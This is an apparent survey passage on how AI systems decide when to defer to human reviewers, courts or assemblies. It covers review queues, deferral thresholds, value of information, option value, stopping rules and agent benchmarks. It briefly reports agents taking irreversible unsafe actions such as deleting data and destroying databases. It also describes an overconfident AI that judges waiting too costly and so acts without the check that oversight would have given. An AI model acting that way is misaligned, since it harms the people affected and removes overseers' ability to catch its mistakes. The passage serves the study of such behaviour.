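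In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it clearly beat a method that sends each case to the best analyst with capacity left. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random. The rival method modelled each analyst separately, so some of the gain may come from DeCCaF's joint model of the team rather than its handling of quotas. The researchers gave the classifier and each analyst about a tenth of the cases each, so the experiment tested who should take each case but not how many cases people should see.

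Both projects use formulas to simulate the analysts. Each simulated analyst's chance of error rises or falls steadily with each feature of an application, a more regular pattern than human judgment follows. The FiFAR paper says that a system for real use would need decisions from real analysts.

Changing availability is also a reason not to train a classifier to complement a particular expert. In the earlier example of a program that could learn only one of two rules, rule B is better with the expert's help, but rule A is better when the expert is away. Leitão and colleagues and Alves and colleagues both favour training the classifier separately for this reason.

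When the limit applies to the total number of reviews, a system can rank cases by the expected benefit of a review and refer the highest-ranked first. In the environmental case study in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), one ranking score was best when people could review 5–10% of cases, another at 15–20% and a third at 30–50%. The benefit also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. In a simulation, the model alone was right 92.7% of the time, but a deferral rule designed for a perfect reviewer lowered that to 91.3% when the reviewer was right only 90% of the time. If reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows, as the simulated reviewers do in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), each extra case also makes later reviews less valuable.

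### When cases wait in line

If cases over today's quota can wait until tomorrow, they form a queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the basic limit that the number of cases times the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. For example, 400 cases a week at 15 minutes each take 100 hours, so a team with 90 hours will fall further behind every week.

Delays become serious well before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to AI output that people must check. If cases arrive at random and the standard deviation of review times equals their mean *s*, the average wait before a review starts is

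$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time that reviewers are busy. With reviews of 10 minutes on average, the wait is 10 minutes if reviewers are busy half the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and more than three hours at 95%. Ten minutes of a reviewer's attention therefore holds up other cases far more on a busy day than on a quiet one.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show mathematically that reviewers have good reason to check less when the queue is long, because every minute on one case delays all those behind it. Reviewers should then let more low- and medium-risk cases through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. There is some empirical evidence of this from patent offices. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less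 likely to be valid.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, include a review queue in their model of deferral. They cite Facebook's mid-2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. In the model, a program provisionally keeps or removes each new post and decides whether to add it to the queue. When a reviewer is free, the program picks the next post from the queue, and the reviewer can reverse the provisional decision.

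Platforms commonly send people the borderline posts, whose estimated harm is close to zero, though reviewing other posts can be more useful. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good a day. Whether the program keeps or removes them, it loses an average of 0.5 units a day per post compared with knowing the truth. Suppose also that 90% of posts of a second type do 4 units of good a day and 10% do 20 units of harm. The program should keep these, since they do 1.6 units of good on average, but it then loses an average of 2 units a day per post because of the harmful ones. Reviewing a post of the second type is therefore worth four times as much.

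Lykouris and Weng's rule multiplies this daily loss by the number of days the post will attract views. It admits the post for review if the total, suitably weighted, exceeds the congestion the post would add, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. A fixed threshold can't adjust to the queue, so it overloads reviewers on busy days and leaves them idle on quiet ones.

Reviews also train the program, but their results arrive only after the post has waited in the queue. A rule that considers only the current post will undervalue reviews. Suppose the program keeps all posts of some type because the few that people have reviewed were harmless. If the queue is long, no single post of that type may seem worth a review. But if the program is wrong about the type, a few reviews could correct its decision on thousands of later posts. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue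 for posts that the program would learn from. Posts in this queue get priority, but it holds only one at a time, so training can't use up the reviewers' capacity.

### A price that rises with the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the cost of a place in the queue. In each round, a language model answers a question. The system receives the model's confidence, then either accepts the answer or sends the question to an expert, behind any others waiting. Each wrong answer has a cost $c_e$, each deferral has a fee, and each waiting question has a holding cost per round.

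Let *h* be the model's accuracy at that level of confidence, *b* the number of questions waiting, and *M*(*b*) the marginal cost of deferral, which is the fee plus the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue one question longer. The best policy is to defer when

$$h < 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}.$$

This is the basic rule, $p < q - c/L$, with an expert who is always right (*q* = 1) and a cost that depends on the queue instead of the fixed *c*.

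The last round is the easiest to calculate, because no more questions will arrive. Suppose an error costs 20, the fee is 1, the holding cost is 1 per round, and the expert has a 50% chance of clearing one question each round. If four questions are already waiting, a new one is fifth in line. Clearing five takes ten rounds on average. There is no holding cost for the round in which the question arrives, so it pays for nine. With the fee, the marginal cost is 10, and the threshold is 1 − 10/20, or 50%. In general, if $\mu$ is the chance of clearing a question in each round,

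$$M(b) = \text{fee} + \text{holding cost} \times \frac{b+1-\mu}{\mu}.$$

| Questions already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 8 | 60% |
| 4 | 10 | 50% |
| 9 | 20 | 0% |

A system that counted only the fee would use a threshold of 95% regardless of queue length. When nine questions are waiting, deferring another adds as much loss as an error, so the system should accept even an answer that is certain to be wrong. In earlier rounds, deferring adds at least as much loss, because the deferred question can also delay questions that haven't arrived yet.

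### Learning only from deferred cases

The system has to learn *h*, which is unknown at first, for each level of confidence. The labels it learns from are selective, because the answers it accepts are never checked. They are also delayed, because the true answer to a deferred question arrives only when the expert reaches it. Learning when to defer therefore takes up some of the expert's time.

Relying on the average accuracy so far can leave a serious error uncorrected. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some level of confidence, and the system accepts answers without review if their estimated accuracy is at least 80%. If the first five answers that the expert checks happen to be right, the system estimates 100% accuracy, accepts every later answer at that level, and gets no more labels that could correct the estimate.

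Saketos and colleagues' algorithm deliberately uses the lowest model accuracy that is still plausible given the labels so far, or zero if there are none. In a run of 100,000 questions, this estimate is only 6% after five right answers out of five, and it takes 63 right answers in a row to reach 80%. The system therefore keeps deferring until it has good evidence that it can stop, although a long queue still lowers the threshold. The researchers proved that the total extra loss from having to learn grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if the model's accuracy is never very close to a threshold. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of that number.

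In the tests, three small language models answered questions from two mathematics data sets and one medical exam data set. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. In place of an expert's answer, the system received the stored correct answer after a simulated wait.

The researchers measured regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy for a system that already knows the model's accuracy. Two algorithms that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times the regret of the best queue-aware version in eight of the nine combinations of model and data set. In the ninth, the model was right about 95% of the time, so it rarely needed the expert and the queue was almost always empty. Where the gap was 450-fold, regret per question was about 0.21 when the queue was ignored and 0.0005 for the queue-aware version, on a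 scale where an error counts as a loss of 1. When the expert cleared every question before the next one arrived, accounting for the queue made no difference.

When a system relied on the average so far, its results depended heavily on early luck. In 100 runs of one test, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. But too much pessimism wastes the expert's time, and a less pessimistic version of the algorithm had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations.

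In a separate simulation, a faster expert made the system much more accurate. The model alone was right 68% of the time. The system was right 77% of the time with an expert who had a 20% chance of finishing a question each round, and 99% of the time with one who always finished immediately.

### A body that hears a handful of questions a year

Collective bodies are at the slow end of that range. Suppose a citizens' assembly can hear three questions this year and an AI has eight it could refer. Referring them would reduce the expected loss from errors by 90, 70, 55, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5, and each hearing costs 10. By the basic rule, six questions are worth referring. But only three fit, so the full cost of a place is 40, which is the 10 for the hearing plus the net gain of 30 that the best excluded question would have brought.

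This is the number to use for *c*. In the earlier example, where an error carries a loss of 100 and the expert is right 95% of the time, raising *c* from 10 to 40 lowers the break-even point from 85% to 55%. If the assembly could hear six questions, *c* would fall back to 10.

Questions usually arrive one at a time, so the AI has to estimate the value of later questions that the current one might crowd out. Suppose one hearing is left this year, and the net benefit of hearing a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If one more question is due after the current one, saving the hearing for it is worth 50 on average, so the current question should be heard only if its net benefit is above 50. This threshold rises to 62.5 if two more questions are due, and to about 70 if three are due. It therefore falls over the year as fewer questions remain.

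The excluded question may also come from someone else. A court hears people's disputes as well as any questions an AI might refer to it, and several AI systems might use the same court. A designer who counts only one system's questions will set the penalty for referring a question too low, because most of the delay falls on other people. Shorter hearings would make room for more questions, but the patent examiners' record suggests that the verdicts could get worse.

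The few verdicts also have to serve as training data. Suppose hearing one question would save 70. Hearing another would save only 25, but its verdict would also help with 30 similar questions, saving 3 on each. The second would save 115 in total, so it should be heard first. Occasionally choosing a post for what the program could learn from it takes a tiny share of Facebook reviewers' time, but an assembly that hears five questions a year would use a fifth of its capacity by choosing even one question for that reason.

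Learning from so few verdicts is slow. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that makes *T* decisions, can ask for the best action at most *k* times, and learns only from those queries. When *k* is small, the total shortfall from the best fixed action is of the order of $T/\sqrt{k}$, so going from 10 verdicts to 40 only halves it. With Saketos and colleagues' main algorithm, an AI that faces 1,000 questions over ten years would need 40 verdicts in a row to agree with it before its estimated accuracy at a single level of confidence reached 80%. At five verdicts a year, that would take eight years.

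### Related questions and fallible verdicts

In Saketos and colleagues' model, each question is independent of the others. Lykouris and Weng let the mix of posts change over time, but the harm from one post still doesn't affect the harm from another of the same type. A court's ruling, however, can set a precedent that settles ten waiting cases or prompts ten new ones. If it settles them, sending the case to the court shortens the queue, so the marginal cost of deferral could be negative, which can't happen in Saketos and colleagues' model. If the same scandal influences all five of an assembly's votes in a year, the AI may learn little more from them than from one.

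Both models also assume that reviewers are always right. The deferral rule can easily allow for a known error rate. If the expert in the last-round example is right 95% of the time whatever the model answers, every threshold above zero falls by five points, to 85% with an empty queue and 45% with four questions waiting. Learning is harder to fix, because when the expert is wrong, the system counts a correct answer from the model as a mistake and has no other labels to check against. If the target were the body's consensus, reviewers would be right by definition, but the system would learn only how often the model agrees with the body.

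Waiting for the outcome may not reveal the truth either. Leitão and colleagues point out that when a shop declines a purchase, it never finds out whether the purchase was fraudulent. If an assembly rejects a policy, nobody sees how the policy would have worked.

The holding cost is also a simplification. It treats each round of waiting as equally harmful and every verdict as usable whenever it arrives, but some would arrive too late to use.

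## Models of delay, deadlines and irreversible decisions

Suppose an AI that moderates a social network asks a court whether a post accusing an election candidate of fraud is lawful, and the ruling takes three months, including any time the case spends in a queue. If the AI leaves the post up in the meantime, a false accusation may keep spreading, but if it takes the post down, voters may miss a true one. If the election is six weeks away, the ruling will come too late to help the candidate or the voters.

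A slow answer can therefore have three costs on top of the query cost *c*: the benefits forgone by not acting sooner, the harm that continues in the meantime, and the risk that the answer is out of date on arrival. If *b*(*t*) and *h*(*t*) are the forgone benefits and the harm over a wait of length *t*, waiting is worthwhile when

$$\text{VoI}(t) > b(t) + h(t) + c,$$

where VoI(*t*) is the value of an answer that arrives after time *t*. A loss can go under *b* or *h*, but not both.

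VoI(*t*) itself falls if the answer may be out of date by the time it arrives. In the earlier example, an error costs 100, the machine is 80% sure and the person is right 95% of the time, so the person's answer is worth 15. If there is a 10% chance that the correct answer will flip before a slow reply arrives, the reply will be right only 86% of the time. It is then worth 6 compared with acting at once, which no longer covers a query cost of 10.

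### Deadlines

Sometimes an AI can wait without loss until a fixed date, when it has to act with or without the answer. It should ask if

$$P(\text{answer in time}) \times \text{VoI} > c.$$

If a timely answer has a value of 15 and the query cost is 10, asking is worthwhile only when the answer has a better than two-in-three chance of arriving in time. If a court is equally likely to take any time from three to twelve months, the deadline must be more than nine months away.

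The average wait can be misleading when there is a deadline. Suppose one assembly always takes eight months, and another takes either two or fourteen months, with equal chances. Both take eight months on average. But if the deadline is in seven months, the first assembly will answer too late, while the second has a 50% chance of answering in time.

A late answer may still help with later cases. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) cites work by Joulani and colleagues showing that, when cases arrive at random, delayed feedback only adds a penalty to a learning system's total regret. In Mou and colleagues' tests with tiring experts, feedback on past answers still helped when it arrived late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), however, studies systems that learn from a person who takes control to correct the systems' mistakes. If the person steps in late, the intervention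 shows how to recover from a large error but not how to correct it early.

### Option value

Waiting matters more when the AI can't undo a mistake. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea of option value, which is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open until they know more.

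Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it alone, and development is permanent. Let *D* be the later benefit if the land is developed and *N* the later benefit if it isn't. Both are uncertain now but will be known by the second period. An owner who has left the land alone can then pick the better of the two, so the option is worth

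$$\mathbb{E}[\max(N, D)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[N], \mathbb{E}[D]).$$

This is the value of information, but only an owner who hasn't yet built can benefit from it. It is never negative, for the same reason that free information never lowers expected utility in Good's theorem.

Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, doing nothing is worth 0, and a verdict would reveal which case applies. In the second row of this table, the AI can reverse a bad action when the verdict arrives, which reduces the total loss from 12 to 3.

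| Plan | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Act now, undo it if the verdict is bad | 10 | −3 | 4.8 |
| Wait for the verdict | 10 | 0 | 6, minus the cost of delay |

Waiting is better as long as the total loss from delay is below 4.8 if the action is irreversible, or below 1.2 if the AI can undo it. At a loss of 0.5 a month, the AI should wait up to 9.6 months in the first case and 2.4 months in the second.

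Both limits equal the chance that the action is bad multiplied by the loss that remains after any attempt to undo it. The size of the possible gain doesn't affect them, as long as acting now is better than doing nothing.

The AI should often ask people even when it shouldn't wait for their answer. In the reversible case, a verdict that arrives after the AI has acted is still worth 3.6, because 40% of the time it reduces the loss from 12 to 3. If delay adds a loss of 2 and the query adds a loss of less than 3.6, the best plan is to act now, ask at the same time and reverse the action if necessary.

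That plan works only if the AI can reverse its action, which software agents often can't. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 75% of the unsafe actions studied were irreversible, most commonly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Noticing a mistake didn't help much on computer-use tasks, where agents recovered from 18% of the first mistakes they noticed and 16% of those they missed.

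### The option to invest later

Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck had stressed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that firms usually can't recover what they invest but can often delay investing. As Fisher recounts, Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to invest to a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. A firm that invests uses up the option. Expecting a profit is not enough to justify investing now, because the profit from waiting may be higher.

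Suppose a factory costs 800 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for 100 this year, and from next year its price will be either 150 or 50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, investing now has an expected profit of 300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is 386 in today's money, so the option to postpone is worth 86.

Fisher argues that this model and the environmental one are equivalent, but their option values can differ. If the firm had to wait a year anyway, learning the price before deciding would be worth 114. The delay itself costs 27, mostly because the firm loses a year's sales, though it saves a year's interest on the 800. Subtracting the 27 from the 114 leaves the 86, after rounding. An AI deciding whether to wait for a verdict needs the equivalent of the 86, because the 114 ignores the cost of delay.

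Option value also depends on how information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original model assumed information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. A court's ruling may fit that assumption, but evidence about how well a policy works usually comes only from trying it, so a small trial may be more useful than waiting. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the general case for holding back applies more widely than economists generally recognise, but it can fail when people are very unwilling to consume less in one period for more in another.

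### When to stop collecting answers

An AI that can ask several people one after another has to decide when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard rule in the 1940s. After each reply, the AI calculates how many times more likely the replies so far are if the true answer is yes than if it is no. It stops when this ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer replies on average.

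Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time. Each yes multiplies the odds of yes by four, and each no divides them by four. If the AI stops asking once one answer is two votes ahead, it is right 94% of the time and needs 2.9 replies on average. A majority vote of five reviewers is about as accurate but always takes five replies.

The limits should be closer together when each reply adds a larger loss. If an error counts as a loss of 100 and each reply, including the delay, counts as a loss of 5, the AI should stop at a two-vote lead. If the loss per reply is 10, the AI should stop after the first reply, and if it is above 30, the AI shouldn't ask at all.

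When most of the cost comes from waiting, it is better to ask people at the same time. Suppose each reply costs 1 and each round of waiting costs 10. The total expected cost, including errors, is then about 21 for asking five people at once, 31 for asking one person, and 38 for asking people in turn until one answer leads by two votes. An assembly has a similar advantage, because it can consult a hundred people without waiting for each in turn.

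Choosing the right questions also reduces the number needed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that after *k* questions with *m* possible answers each, the chance of choosing the wrong action is at most $m^{-k}$. Three questions with four answers each would bring it below 2%. The proof assumes that every answer eliminates most of the remaining wrong possibilities, which a vague or mistaken reply wouldn't do.

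### Asking a mentor before an irreparable mistake

In the models so far, the AI knows what could go wrong and how likely it is. A learning system may not know which actions are dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but the agent can't tell in advance which is which. It can't learn by trial and error either, because it can't undo its first choice.

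Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor for help. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable mistake, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of its chances at each step. A low average risk is not enough, because the risk builds up over time. For example, a one-in-10,000 risk at each step makes catastrophe almost certain over a million steps. They require both the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help to shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows.

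In general, an agent cannot both rarely ask a mentor for help and reliably avoid catastrophe. The proof uses a counterexample in which situations fall into many groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most groups, so over a long enough run it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

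The guarantee becomes possible with two more assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, and an action the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent learns to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. The agent therefore makes few mistakes, and only in familiar situations, where each adds little risk.

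Over *T* steps, the number of queries grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the 2024 paper and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the 2025 one, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the newer formula gives about 32,000 queries in a million steps if *n* is 1, and about 530,000 if *n* is 10. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but very slowly in any complicated setting.

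The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from safety to rewards, so that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even though some mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly.

Both proofs require a mentor who answers instantly. At each step, the agent sees the situation, asks, hears the answer and only then acts. If the answer came even one step later, the agent would have to act alone in the unfamiliar situations where the proof puts no limit on the damage. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent would already be in one or the other by the time a late answer arrived. A court could act as this kind of mentor only if the agent could safely pause until the ruling.

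The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) needs far fewer handovers for safety. Its actual rewards are between 0 and 1, but it treats rewards as low as −*L* as possible. Once it has come to expect high rewards, trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted future reward drops too low, and also at random times to learn from the mentor. Over $T$ steps, the random handovers take up on the order of $T^{2/3}\log T$ steps. The expected number of safety handovers stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

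If *L* is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. But the required *L* doubles with every extra bit in that program, and the limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to *L*. The ideal agent is also impossible to compute, avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and still needs a mentor who can take over at once.

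Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. They note that an agent may have to stay safe by itself until help arrives. Their agent follows an existing policy in situations close to those where the policy is known to work, and gradually learns where else the policy is safe. Its average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks towards zero if the mix of situations stays the same. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent can't find out whether acting is safe without risking a catastrophe.

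### How quickly an answer loses its value

An agent that keeps working while it waits may make the answer less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound. If *C*(*t*) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, then

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big).$$

They assume the agent can't undo this work, so if half of it depends on the missing information, the answer keeps at most half its value.

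The study tested how quickly the value falls by removing a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it at set points during the work. The agents couldn't ask for it themselves. The experiments used four language models, all since superseded, and more than 6,000 runs. This table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for the groups with the clearest results.

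| Missing information | Never missing | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: data source | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Coding: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Coding: data source | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Coding: rule or limit | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

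In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 30% of the way through gave about a quarter of the benefit of learning it at 10%. An agent that starts with the wrong goal may choose the wrong tools and waste most of its later steps. A missing data source affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring.

The coding results contradict Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Coding agents were more successful with every kind of information than without it, even when it arrived at the 90% point. However, some coding tasks needed only one action, so all five "times" in those tasks were the same moment, which makes the decline look slower than it is. Each row also covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns may be due to chance. A third set of tasks, based on office work, was so difficult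 that timing made no clear difference.

These figures measure the effect of continuing to work without an answer, not of pausing. An agent that would finish in an hour can't get an assembly's view of its goal before the 10% point unless it stops and waits. Asking a slow body about the goal makes more sense before the work begins.

### When waiting does harm

Choosing to wait can also harm people. If an AI could approve a treatment today that would save ten lives a month, a nine-month consultation could lead to 90 avoidable deaths. Liaw and Plaut's model leaves out such losses because abstaining always scores zero.

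The usual reply is to count those lives as part of the loss from delay. In the example with the irreversible action, if each month of waiting means a loss of 1, the AI should wait for a verdict that will take four months but not for one that will take five. Option value can also favour acting immediately. If an AI that runs a city's water supply suspects contamination, it should shut off the water and ask for a verdict at the same time, because it can reopen the supply later but can't undo a poisoning.

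This reply works only if the estimate of the harm from waiting is sound. In the same example, an AI that puts the total harm at 4 will wait for the court, and one that puts it at 5 will act alone. An AI that is too optimistic about its plan will also overestimate the harm of postponing it, so the mistake that the court could have caught becomes the AI's reason for not waiting. Someone else could set the value for this harm or the longest acceptable wait in advance, but they would have to decide how to weigh the people harmed by waiting against those harmed by a wrong decision.

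## Experiments on AI agents that choose when to ask

To apply the value-of-information formula, an agent needs probabilities for what the user wants and for how the user would answer. Dong and colleagues get both by prompting a language model. The model gives each possible goal a probability and proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it predicts the reply under each goal, then re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that reply. The agent uses these estimates to calculate the value of each question, and asks the best one if it is valuable enough to justify asking. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that help only in combination.

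Dong and colleagues tested this method on four tasks with simulated users:

- **Animals:** identify one of 100 animals through yes-or-no questions, for 1 point.
- **Diagnosis:** identify one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, for 10 points.
- **Flights:** predict which of three flights a customer will pick, given five earlier choices.
- **Shopping:** buy a product online after the researchers have removed details such as size or colour from the request.

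The comparison agents either never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, used their own judgment, or stopped asking once their stated confidence passed a threshold. This table gives combined scores for animals and diagnosis with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. The scores correspond to ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before subtracting the penalty for questions.

| Price per question | Best alternative, tuned for that price | Value-of-information agent |
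|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 (stop at 90% confidence) | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 (stop at 90% confidence) | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 (stop at 50% confidence) | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never ask) | −0.96 |

The largest gain, 1.36 points, occurred when the price of asking was 0.05, which Dong and colleagues count as high. But the agent did worse than the best alternative at 0.10, and at 0.20 it would have done better never to ask. An agent with accurate beliefs wouldn't lose on average by following this rule, so this one probably overestimated the value of the answers. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 4.05 against 3.79 for the same model, tasks and price.

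When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini cut its questions per animal from 8.5 to 4.2, but GPT-4.1 barely changed, going from 11.8 to 11.5. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 did as well with an average of 1.5 questions as with a fixed four questions. On the shopping task, never asking was slightly better at the higher penalty.

Two examples show the advantage of taking the stakes into account. In a medical diagnosis, a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped the agent after nine questions, when it had the wrong disease. The value-of-information agent asked four more questions and got the right one. In an animal-guessing game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the right animal, while the threshold agent continued to seventeen.

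### Limiting the number of questions

A simpler approach is to allow the agent a fixed number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this with eight models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks. GPT-5.5 played the customers and revealed their preferences only when asked. Identity checks and other exchanges that company policy required didn't count towards the limit.

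Each question used one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the customer had already answered it. A language model rated the questions. Without a limit, the agents earned an average of 49.4 points out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
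|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86–94% of their total score under these limits, but much of that score didn't depend on asking. The last column better measures the loss caused by the limits. Questions beyond an allowance of three earned 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the usual return. A limit therefore suits customers who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention.

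Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%. Checking each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier answers cut it by a further 13%, with little loss of reward. Agents that asked more questions didn't always gain more from them. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

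Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Dong and colleagues' rule. With three GPT models under the same limits, it scored 4.6 points lower than the limit alone when both used the same amount of attention. This isn't strong evidence against the original rule, because the adapted version left out the stakes, which are the main reason to use the value of information instead of a confidence threshold. It valued a question only by how much the answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation.

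Two human annotators compared pairs of transcripts to check the attention measure. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they picked the one that scored higher on the measure as more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. They were reading other people's conversations, though, so the result doesn't show how tired a customer would become.

### Finding the facts that matter

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the value of a question without relying on a model's judgment. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows facts missing from them. For example, one vehicle may have to return by 10:00 today instead of 11:40.

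Since each task is an optimisation problem, a solver can calculate how much it matters that a fact is unknown. Let $\ell_0(x)$ be the loss from plan *x* if the records are right, and $\ell_1(x)$ the loss if the hidden fact holds. The loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1, or exactly 1 if nobody could carry the plan out. The value of the fact is the regret that even the safest plan leaves:

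$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\, \ell_1(x)\}.$$

In one task, the agent blends ingredients for sweets, and the best possible profit is $2,800. An outdated price for glucose syrup would make that profit look like $3,250, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the regret is zero. An outdated price for maltose leads to a different blend with a regret of 0.093, so the agent should ask about the maltose price.

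Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, the regret from not knowing a vehicle's earlier return time was 0.353 for an agent with only the records and 0.007 for one that knew all the other hidden facts. The formula uses the worst case, so it needs no probabilities, but it gives an unlikely road closure the same value as a likely one.

Tang and colleagues paired facts that affected the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not. This table gives results from tests with a simulated operator, for the first plan each model submitted, before any feedback.

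| Model | Average loss if told every fact | Average loss if it had to ask | Useful facts learned | Similar but useless facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had to ask for facts, 58–98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts. They were only slightly better at finding useful facts than useless ones, and on 17 larger tasks that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these larger tasks and found 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the useless ones.

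Rejecting bad plans and allowing up to two revisions reduced average losses substantially, to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash improved too, even though it asked fewer than one question per task, so a good final plan isn't evidence that the agent asked good questions.

### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can't judge how useful an answer would be if it doesn't notice that information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five such gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick a stop must be. Agents usually discover the gaps only after starting work. They can question a language model that plays the human, but it gives the missing fact only if the question is about one of the gaps.

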